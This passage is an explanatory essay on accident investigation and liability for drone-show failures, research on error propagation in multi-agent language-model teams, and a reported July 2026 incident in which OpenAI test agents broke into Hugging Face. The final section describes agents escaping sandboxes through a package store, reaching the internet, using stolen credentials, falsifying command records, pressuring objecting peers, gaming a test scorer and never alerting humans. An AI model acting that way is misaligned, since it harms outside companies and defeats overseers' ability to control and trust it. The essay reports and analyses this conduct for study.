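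The ATSB (2026) said in late May that it was still collecting evidence for its investigation. It planned to interview those involved and review video and flight data, and it expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026. Until then, the main account of the cause comes from the company whose drones fell.

In *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts use the Sydney accident to argue that regulators and industry concentrate on preventing failures and say too little about what an aircraft should do after one. They also state that responsibility for handling an emergency moves from the pilot to an autonomous aircraft. The aircraft does take over choosing where to land, but not blame or liability. If a drone lands on someone because its fail-safe always makes it land straight down, the people who chose that rule and those who chose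 to fly the drone above a crowd still have to answer for the harm.

### Causes, blame and compensation

The ATSB states that its job is not to apportion blame or help determine liability. People are more likely to admit mistakes to an investigator who will not punish them, and the Orlando pilot's remarks about his checklist are an example. Courts have to reach their own conclusions from other evidence, because Australia's Transport Safety Investigation Act makes the ATSB's final reports inadmissible in civil and criminal proceedings, with an exception for coroners' inquests, and US law bars the use of the NTSB's own accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

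The ATSB named seven contributing factors in Melbourne. Two describe the wind, and the other five concern the pilot or the crew. It listed the operator's and manufacturer's shortcomings separately, as factors that increased risk. This division partly reflects what investigators could prove. A screen recording shows what the pilot did at 18:17, but nobody can rerun the evening with a better checklist to find out whether the crew would have tested the wind. A standard of proof that suits an inquiry into causes can therefore make an individual's decisions look more important than an organisation's omissions, and readers can easily mistake the list of causes for a verdict.

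The ATSB did not count the missing wind alarm as a contributing factor. It reasoned that an alarm would have had to tell the pilot about both the readout and the excess wind, and it could not determine whether a hypothetical alarm would have done so. That seems too cautious. The software already used pop-up warnings for failed commands, and a pop-up stating that the wind was above the limit would have told the pilot both things. The pilot had already seen dozens of errors and might still have continued, but would have known what they meant. Damoda thought pilots should monitor the readout themselves. It told the ATSB that an alarm was technically possible and under discussion but gave no later update, so the ATSB formally recommended an alarm. Liability law determines whether a missing alarm makes a product defective.

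Both operators whose accidents have a final report changed their procedures. The Australian Traffic Network now requires two approved pilots at every show and a wind test at show height. In *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), the ATSB's chief commissioner, Angus Mitchell, said that operators should have systems to ensure pilots know what their software can do. Sky Elements accepted the NTSB's findings and said that its procedures "were not followed that night", which implies that the pilot was at fault. But the company has since introduced a second certified pilot, signed checklists, independent verification and locked flight settings. These changes suggest that its earlier procedures relied too much on one person remembering every step under time pressure.

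Regulators can act without waiting for an investigator or a court. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had permitted the Orlando show and opened its own investigation within days of the accident, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Probes Holiday Drone Show Accident That Injured a Boy in Florida* (2024). By the time the NTSB published its preliminary report in January, the FAA had suspended the waiver that let Sky Elements fly at night and near crowds, Fox News (2025) reported. The FAA also took part in the NTSB's investigation of the show it had permitted.

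Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority had approved both the Melbourne pilot and the operator's manual. Its permission did not require a second pilot, and neither the permission nor the company's manuals required the teamwork training that airline crews receive. The ATSB's report describes how poorly the crew shared the work but assigns no safety issue to the regulator.

Clients influence a show mainly through money and timing. In Melbourne, the client had asked for a decision by 18:15, and at 18:17 the pilot messaged that the show could go ahead. The ATSB concluded that expectations from the client and the company's own managers probably added to the pressure on the pilot, though it reported no demand to fly above the wind limit. In Sydney, the NSW Government's *Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay* had promoted the festival's programme of 22 drone shows as its biggest ever. Within a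 week of the accident, organisers had replaced the remaining shows with fireworks, which a client can do without knowing who was at fault.

The injured boy's mother sued Sky Elements and the City of Orlando, which had hired the company. FOX 35 Orlando reports that the parties have reached a confidential settlement that still needs a judge's approval. If the judge approves it, the family will be paid, but the public may never learn how much the city and the company each pay.

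## Experiments with one wrong agent in a team of language models

Language-model agents work together almost entirely by sending each other text, so a false statement from one can mislead all the rest. Researchers have planted errors in such teams or followed errors the models made themselves, and the results seem to conflict. In one study, one outdated notice spread to every agent in five of six teams. In another, errors shrank by about a third along chains of three agents. The two studies used different kinds of error, gave later agents different chances to correct them, and counted different things.

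### How a false statement becomes a premise

An agent of this kind is a language model that a program runs in a loop. As Reid and colleagues describe it, the model plans a step, the program carries it out with the available tools, and the model reads the result and plans again. In a team, each agent has a role, and its text output becomes part of the next agent's input.

Suppose three agents prepare a purchase of 500 machine parts, with a spending limit of €8,000. Agent 1 looks up the price and writes €12, although the supplier's page says €21. Agent 2 multiplies correctly and gets €6,000, when the true cost is €10,500. Agent 3 sees that €6,000 is under the limit and recommends the purchase. Only agent 1 made a mistake, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal it. The final recommendation may not mention the €12 price, so a search for the wrong number could miss it too.

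Agents 2 and 3 are vulnerable in the same way as the drone that accepted any position its neighbour broadcast. But a language model can sometimes notice that a statement looks wrong. If agent 3 has information suggesting such parts usually cost about €20, it may question the total. How far an error spreads therefore depends on how often the receiving agents reject it. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do best in work such as programming, where a computer can check the result quickly. In long-range planning, agents often have nothing to check a plan against, and an early error compounds in every later step.

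### Chains, hierarchies and all-to-all teams

Teams differ in which agents read which messages. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next and gets nothing back. In a hierarchy, one agent directs or judges the work of the others. In an all-to-all team, every agent reads every message.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared the three types in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They ran six existing systems, two of each type, with two to five agents each, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. The tasks were writing code, solving arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, translating sentences, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. The paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in 2025, while the three later studies discussed below are preprints.

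One agent in each team was faulty, and the others were not told. The researchers either rewrote its role description so that it did its job while adding errors that were hard to notice, or intercepted its messages and corrupted a fifth of the lines. On average, the faulty agent reduced performance by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in all-to-all teams and 23.7% in chains.

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to the agent at the top, which sees several answers to the same question and can compare them. A group of robots that may include a liar needs a fourth member for much the same reason. In the chains, the faulty agent wrote the code, and no other agent wrote a version to compare it with. The comparison also favours hierarchies because the faulty agent was always a debater or a problem solver, never the judge.

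The damage also depended on the task. Performance fell by 22.6% in coding, 9.9% in arithmetic, 5.4% in judging answers and 4.7% in translation. A single bad line can make a whole program fail, and although code is easy to check, checking only helps if some agent does it and acts on the result. Code that had valid syntax but did the wrong thing caused more damage than code with syntax errors.

A more capable model did not make the teams safer. When the researchers rewrote the role description, the loss was 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and 18.2% with GPT-4o. The GPT-3.5 agents often lost track of the instruction to make errors and corrected their work when others objected, while GPT-4o followed the instruction more reliably. In a few cases, planted errors helped. One debating team scored up to 12.1% better at judging answers when its messages were corrupted, perhaps because the errors prompted debate.

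### A planted notice that spread to whole teams

These figures measure the damage to the final answer. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead followed one false statement from agent to agent. They used six popular frameworks for building agent teams, with three or four agents in each, but their preprint does not name the model the agents ran on. In the first agent's standing instructions, they planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

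In chains, the error spread one agent at a time. In star-shaped teams, where a central agent directs the workers, it spread to all of them once the central agent adopted it. In all-to-all teams, it reached everyone within three steps. By the end, all the agents had adopted it in five of the six frameworks, and 89% had in the sixth, a chain. Some of these teams included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, but a reviewer with no independent source had little basis for rejecting the notice.

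A hierarchy withstands errors from subordinates much better than errors from the top. In two star-shaped teams, an error that the researchers planted in the central agent infected 100% of the team. When they planted it in a worker, the infection rate was 16% in one team and 10% in the other. The lower rates agree with Huang and colleagues, whose hierarchies coped well with a faulty subordinate.

Xie and colleagues also derived a condition for a small error to grow:

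βρ(A) > δ

β is the probability that an agent adopts the error from another agent's message in one round, and δ is the probability that an agent drops it. ρ(A), the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly the connections feed an error back into the team. For four agents it is 3 if they all read each other, about 1.7 in a star with messages in both directions, and 0 in a one-way chain. Fitting the model to data from an undefended all-to-all team gave β = 0.26 and δ = 0.10. Because βρ(A) = 0.26 × 3 = 0.78 is well above δ, the model predicts that the error will grow, as it did in the experiment.

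The condition does not predict when an error will spread through a chain. Chains have ρ(A) = 0, so they can never meet the condition, yet the planted notice reached nearly every agent in the chains tested. The formula describes growth through feedback, which requires messages to travel in loops. An error can pass once through a whole chain without feedback.

Planting the notice in the standing instructions also made it unusually influential, because a model normally treats its instructions as authoritative. When the researchers put a plain false claim in an ordinary message instead, it rarely reached the final product, although it did in 47% of runs with one combination of framework and task. Claims worded to sound official spread much further.

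### Errors that shrank along a chain

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found the opposite pattern. Their main experiment followed unsupported claims, or hallucinations, that the models produced by themselves, with no planted error. They asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct about ten topics, including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire, in 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three. Each agent after the first received the original request and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

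To measure errors, the researchers split each answer into individual claims and scored each claim from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported). They based the score partly on a comparison with reference facts and partly on a language model's rating. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains. With this many runs, these results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

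Between one agent and the next, 35% of the tracked claims were corrected and 19% became less wrong. Another 21% stayed as false as before, and 7% got worse. Most of the remaining claims disappeared, and in about 4% of cases the next agent spoiled or removed a claim that had been true.

This is good evidence that agents can correct each other's work, but it has two weaknesses. First, factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. An agent can lower the hallucination score by deleting doubtful claims, but if it also deletes true claims or makes them vaguer, the answer becomes less informative. Second, the hallucination score is not the share of claims that are false. Part of the formula raises the score for claims that resemble known types of error, so even a true claim can score above zero.

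The order of the models is a bigger problem. The average reported for GPT-5.3 exactly matches the average for first position, and the average for LLaMA matches the average for third position. GPT-5.3 therefore seems to have always gone first and LLaMA last in the main experiment, so some of the improvement may be due only to LLaMA writing answers that score higher.

A further test with all six orders helps separate the two effects. Chains that ended with LLaMA had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338. But GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it went first, so it did clearly better when it could see two earlier answers. These figures suggest that a little over half of the fall in score comes from revising earlier work, and the rest from finishing with a model that scores better.

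### When the error rate rises and when it falls

A small model of a chain shows how the same team can make errors more common or less common. Let e be the probability that the text reaching an agent contains an error. The agent passes on an incoming error with probability a and, independently, adds a new one with probability b. Its own text is free of errors only if neither happens, so the error rate after this agent is

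e′ = 1 − (1 − ae)(1 − b) = b + a(1 − b)e

The rate stops changing when e′ = e, which happens at

e* = b / (1 − a(1 − b))

The error rate falls along the chain if the first agent's rate is above e* and rises if it is below. The table uses b = 0.1 throughout, so each agent adds an error one time in ten.

| Chance of passing on an error (a) | After agent 1 | After agent 2 | After agent 3 | Rate in a very long chain |
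|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 29% | 23% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 44% | 46% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 14% | 21% | 53% |

When the first agent in a chain is poor and the later agents check carefully, errors become rarer along the chain. But when the first agent is excellent, errors become more common even if the later agents catch half of the errors they receive, because each one adds errors of its own.

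Jamshidi and colleagues use a similar equation, in which each score is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant. If the agents in such a chain are identical, each fall in the rate is smaller than the one before. Their averages imply falls of about 0.071 and then 0.079, which is another sign that the agents were not interchangeable.

### Why both results can be right

The choice of measure explains part of the conflict. Xie and colleagues counted the agents that had adopted the error, while Jamshidi and colleagues compared the last text with the first. The count can grow even as the error becomes less likely to survive. Suppose a chain has four agents, the first carries a planted error, and each later agent passes it on with probability 0.9. The error reaches the last agent with probability 0.9³, or 73%, but the expected share of agents that have adopted it grows from 25% at the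 start to 86%. With a probability of 0.5, the error has only a 12.5% chance of reaching the last agent, and the expected share still grows to 47%.

But the measures cannot explain everything. For an error to infect 89% of a four-agent chain, agents must pass it on with a probability of about 0.93 at each step. In the study by Jamshidi and colleagues, only about 29% of tracked claims stayed false or got worse at each step, so those agents did correct errors more often.

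These agents had a better chance to spot the error because they all answered the same question, could see the original request, and were dealing with subjects common in models' training text. In the teams that Xie and colleagues studied, the agents had different jobs, and no agent could have learned from its training whether a particular data source had moved. The purchasing team is in the same position, so Agent 3 can spot a false date for the Roman Empire more easily than a wrong price for a machine part.

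Corrections also seem to depend on the subject when agents answer the same question. Hallucination scores averaged 0.265 for photosynthesis and 0.487 for black holes. The most direct test would plant the same error in both kinds of team and use both measures. Jamshidi and colleagues list planted errors and chains of five and seven agents in their design, but they report no separate results for them.

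### Predicting a team's response from its members

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how much an error would change a team's answer by measuring each agent separately. They ran every question twice, once normally and once with a planted error, keeping everything else the same. A language model then scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs on four scales: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task.

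From these scores they estimated two things for each agent: how much of a change elsewhere in the team shows up in the agent's input, and how much of a change in its input shows up in its output. Their main equation combines these estimates:

ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + W^L)MBz

The measured change where the error enters is z. B describes how that change enters the inputs of the affected agents, and M describes how each agent responds to a change in its input. W carries a change from one agent's output through the next agent's input to its output. I leaves a change unchanged and accounts for agents that receive the error directly. W² covers paths with two handovers, and so on up to the longest path, which has L handovers. C selects the final answer, and ŷ is the predicted change in that answer. All of these are tables of numbers because the model tracks four kinds of error at once.

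Suppose that there is only one kind of error and that three agents form a chain. Each agent's output changes by half as much as its input (M = 0.5), and 80% of that change appears in the next agent's input. Each handover then multiplies the change by 0.8 × 0.5, so W = 0.4. If an error of size 1 enters only at agent 1, the final answer changes by 0.4² × 0.5 = 0.08. If every agent receives the same error directly, the contributions from agents 3, 2 and 1 add up to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.78, almost ten times as much.

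Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models, with 9, 14 and 122 billion parameters, in six arrangements, on questions that require facts from several documents. An error given to one agent reduced accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The same kind of error in the input shared by all the agents reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 points. The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when all the agents received the error. In reliability engineering terms, the teams coped fairly well with an error that could cascade from one agent to the others, but badly with a common cause.

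The equation was better at ranking sensitivity to errors than at predicting the size of the change they caused. The rank correlation between predicted and observed sensitivity averaged 0.84 across the three models, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that related the planted error directly to the final answer. But the average error in the predicted size of the change was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly below the simpler method's 0.25 or 0.26. A developer could use the equation to find out which of several designs is most sensitive to errors, but not to estimate how often a design will give wrong answers, because a large change in the text need not make the answer wrong.

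The scoring is another weak point because, for these predictions, the model that scored the changes also received information about the planted error, with an instruction not to use it as evidence. Yu and colleagues later checked a stricter scoring method against GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, but acknowledge that this check does not validate the earlier scores.

### When every agent runs the same model

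A shared model can act as a common cause of failure even if nobody plants an error. A reviewer built on the same model as the writer may accept a false claim because the model learned the same mistake in training. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of false claims. If two reviewers miss claims independently, both miss 4% of them. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a flaw in the shared model, the beta-factor formula gives 11% missed by both, and adding a third reviewer lowers the share missed by all only to 10.1%.

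None of the four studies measured how many mistakes agents share. Jamshidi and colleagues provide the closest evidence. A single agent had a hallucination score of 0.418. Repeated revision by the same model reduced it to 0.371, and the chain of three different models reduced it to 0.272. At first sight, mixing models more than triples the improvement.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the mixed chain ended with LLaMA. The single agent's score suggests that it was GPT-5.3 revising its own work. If so, the mixed chains that ended with GPT-5.3, which scored about 0.33, are a fairer comparison. The benefit of mixing then shrinks from about 0.10 to 0.04, and some of what remains could come from differences in how often the text was revised. The result is in the expected direction but only weakly supports mixed teams.

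Different models can also rely on the same false source, as the purchasing agents would if they all used the same outdated price list. Giving one agent relevant documents, a technique called retrieval, produced a hallucination score of 0.333 in one table of the preprint and 0.352 in another. Both scores are better than the one for revision by the same model, and factual accuracy was higher than in the mixed chain. Independent evidence may therefore be at least as useful as an independent model.

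Huang et al. and Yu et al. used the same model for every agent in a team, so their experiments do not show whether a team of different models would resist a planted error better.

### What checking achieves and costs

Huang and colleagues tried two defences. They instructed every agent to challenge what it received, and they added an inspector agent that reviewed and corrected messages. Used together in the two most vulnerable systems, these defences recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance, though the inspector can also make mistakes.

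Xie and colleagues built a more elaborate check between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims already confirmed. It lets supported claims through and sends contradicted ones back to be rewritten. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the light version forwards it with a warning label, the selective version verifies it if it comes from a central agent, and the strict version always verifies it against a knowledge base that the researchers built.

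The table gives averages for three frameworks, with both plain and official-sounding false claims. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and developers usually pay by the token.

| Defence | Final product free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per successful run | Time per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent checks its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
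| Light claim check | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Selective claim check | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict claim check | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |
| Guardrail that replaces unsafe messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 s |
| Limits on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 s |

Self-checking did worst at keeping the error out, as expected, since the agent has no new information with which to judge its own claim. The guardrail and the limits on who may act next kept the error out of most final products, but usually by disrupting the work so badly that the team produced nothing usable. Both defences therefore look fairly successful if one reads only the first column.

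The light check gives most of the benefit. Strict checking uses 2.7 times as many tokens and raises the share of usable, error-free products by only five percentage points. The extra checking may be worthwhile for a medical report but not for a meeting summary. Results could be worse in practice, because a company may have no knowledge base that covers the claims its agents make.

Detecting the error barely helped when the check could not act on it. When Xie and colleagues kept the strict check but removed its power to block a message or send it back, only 3.1% of final products were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The agents still used 34,991 tokens per run, nearly five times as many as with no defence.

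Even the full check may only delay the spread of the error. In the all-to-all team, the light version reduced β from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of infected agents at the end of the run fell from 76% to 17%. But the estimate of δ was also close to zero, so βρ(A) was still larger than δ. Under the researchers' condition, the error would keep spreading slowly if the team worked for long enough. The experiments were short, and a team that runs for days might need to recheck old claims as well as new ones.

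Yu and colleagues tried to save money by giving retrieved documents to only one agent, which they chose with the help of their model. Compared with using no documents, this raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used 1.7 to 1.8 times as many tokens as giving them to the chosen one, and was more accurate with two of the three models. These tests had no planted errors, so they show that evidence improves a team's answers in general, but not whether it removes a particular false claim.

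Who can add such checks depends on who runs the agents. A company that runs the whole purchasing team can make agent 2 open the supplier's page before multiplying. If it relies instead on a reviewer that sees only the other agents' text, it would have trouble passing Thompson's test for excusable ignorance, now that published experiments have shown such reviewers failing. If agent 1 belongs to the supplier, the buyer can still check the price when it arrives but cannot correct the agent that keeps sending it.

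## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 software agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, where one agent's discovery could reach all the rest. Nobody had planted an error in these agents, as researchers did in the laboratory teams. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one model, and there is evidence both that they picked up the behaviour from each other and that they were all inclined to it from the start.

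Most of that evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI reconstructed the intrusion in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages to each other and their written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group that also published the report.

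### The test and the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a specified weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

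From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). They had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared package store. Agents found that they could leave messages in this store and use its weaknesses to reach the internet. Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and had never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

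| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package store asking others for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the store |
| 4 to 6 July | The store fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
| 8 July | Agents taking ExploitGym set up new message boards |
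| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posts them |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in public |

The agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and took full control of at least one server. They also downloaded four private code repositories, credentials, and a limited amount of private data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

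### How the agents took up each other's goals

An agent that had concluded its task was impossible started the main board by asking whether other agents had any ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including code and stolen credentials.

The agents also gave each other work. The founder passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became a leading organiser, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

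Much of this work rested on a false belief. Within hours, the agents had found out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, and they could have passed by submitting those flags. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. This belief shaped days of work by hundreds of agents, which tried to deceive a check that OpenAI's version didn't have. Like the outdated notice that Xie and colleagues planted in their teams, the belief was plausible, seemed to come from an authority, and was hard to test from inside the team.

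The interest in Hugging Face grew out of that work. On 9 July the founder noticed a restricted dataset there and asked whether anyone had credentials, and the next day another agent found some. Early on 11 July that agent got a Hugging Face server to release internal data. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

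Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the reasons each one gave. They did not have time to check the results in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or reach it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
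| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned the work, or as part of a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

They concluded that the main motive was to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlap so much in the table that I think the difference matters little. The low figure for assignments matters more here, because it suggests that most agents joined without being told to. They read that the attack was under way and adopted its goal.

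The agents also did not seem to be trying to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest. To learn about the scorer, organisers recruited agents with little computing budget left to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent promised to disable its own target program, then tried to delay. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent decided to go ahead, but the report does not confirm that it disabled the program. A human supervisor looking only at that agent's task would have seen no reason for it to sabotage itself.

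### Agents that objected

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another agent that paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised. A different agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

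Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A second carried on with the attack but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. In their clearest case of one agent stopping another, an agent had found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that vetoed it had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. It apparently objected to deceiving a person but not to using stolen credentials.

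No agent is known to have alerted a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. One agent that came across a private key called for urgent containment, but it posted this to the message board. The robots in earlier sections reported faults to neighbours that might be faulty themselves. Here, nearly all the agents that could have received a warning were taking part in the activity they would have been warned about.

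### One agent's discovery or a tendency in every copy

It seems unlikely that removing one faulty agent would have prevented the intrusion, so a single agent probably did not cause it. Other agents had set up a different board about five hours before the founder of the main one posted its first message. The credentials were already exposed online, and agents in a separate training run had found and used other exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. The founder's request for help was also harmless in itself.

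There is good evidence that the agents shared a tendency. OpenAI erased every message when it rebuilt the package store in early July, but new agents were communicating through the store again within about two days. Agents also invented the same things separately. Two came up with personal mailboxes, apparently without copying each other, and several found ways to falsify the record of their own commands before one agent's method became popular.

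The difficulty of the tasks was also a common cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. Agents that worked longer on a task were also more likely to find and use the board.

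There is equally good evidence that the behaviour spread between agents. A shared tendency can explain why many agents were willing to attack Hugging Face, but not why hundreds began within hours of one post. Only one agent had to find the credentials, and only one had to find the first way in. Agents also said in their reasoning that they were following their peers. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident.

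An invented example shows how the two causes work together. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into an outside company by itself. If the agents are isolated, an average of 1.2 get in, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. If they share a board and 700 of them use whatever the first one finds, the average rises to about 490. Better training that halved each agent's chance would also halve the average for isolated agents, to 0.6. It would reduce the average for agents sharing a board by only about a third, to 316, because one success is still enough for all 700. Closing the board limits the size of the attack far more than this training does, but it leaves a 70% chance that some agent breaks in.

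The two causes were probably connected even before July. OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents had an unintended message board and internet access through the store. In rare cases, agents in training learned to use improvised channels, and the training reinforced this behaviour. One agent's note in May could therefore have influenced later agents in two ways. They could read it, and if answering such notes helped agents complete their tasks, training made every later copy of the model more likely to look for notes, a tendency that erasing the board would not remove.

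Some of the spread was between different models. GPT-5.6 Sol agents used the board and reproduced part of the attack. On 19 July, agents running on a third model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI trained all three models, so these events do not show how another company's model would have behaved.

### What the logs cannot settle

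Researchers could separate the two causes by running the same model on the same tasks, once with a board and once without. Neither report describes such a test. The transcripts can't replace one, because OpenAI selected nearly all of them by searching for agents that had used the board. They contain almost nothing about the tens of thousands of agents that never found it. Those agents may also have tried and failed to break into outside systems, or most may have kept to their tasks. The figure of over 90% has the same limitation, since it describes agents that had already spent hours reading messages about how to cheat.

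An agent's written reasoning is also weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. An agent that wrote that its peers were attacking Hugging Face might have attacked even if they had not been.

Some of the records are incomplete or false. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They had to reconstruct the time of most actions, which makes it harder to establish which of two similar ideas came first. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain commands or results that the agents falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. The investigators also do not know why many agents, including every main coordinator of the attack, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. Something outside the agents probably shut them down, so nobody can tell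 how far the attack would have gone.

The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent it reviews has this weakness, which affects much of the evidence about the agents' motives.

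OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. It also removed some details about how it had trained the research model, citing intellectual property. The evidence that training made the tendency stronger therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, work that could take weeks or months.

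### The warnings OpenAI missed

Hugging Face detected, stopped and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose model had attacked it. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

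OpenAI discovered the connection while investigating a different attack. On 19 July, its monitoring flagged unusual activity by agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July, a week after shutting the agents out, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. After the store failed on 4 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator access. They fixed the weakness they knew about, and the tests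 resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for the response in July were unaware of the board and its significance. That may excuse those individuals, depending on what they had asked and what others had told them. It is a much weaker excuse for the company, because its staff had seen the board in May and again in June. This is close to Thompson's problem of many hands. The kind of named overseer he proposed could have put these observations together, but would also have needed the power to stop a test.

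### What OpenAI accepted, paused and changed

OpenAI accepted that its models had carried out the intrusion, which it called a "warning shot", and described the agents' actions as unintended. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Lack of intent does not rule out negligence, and it may not settle who should pay. The Record noted in July that liability was unresolved and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement.

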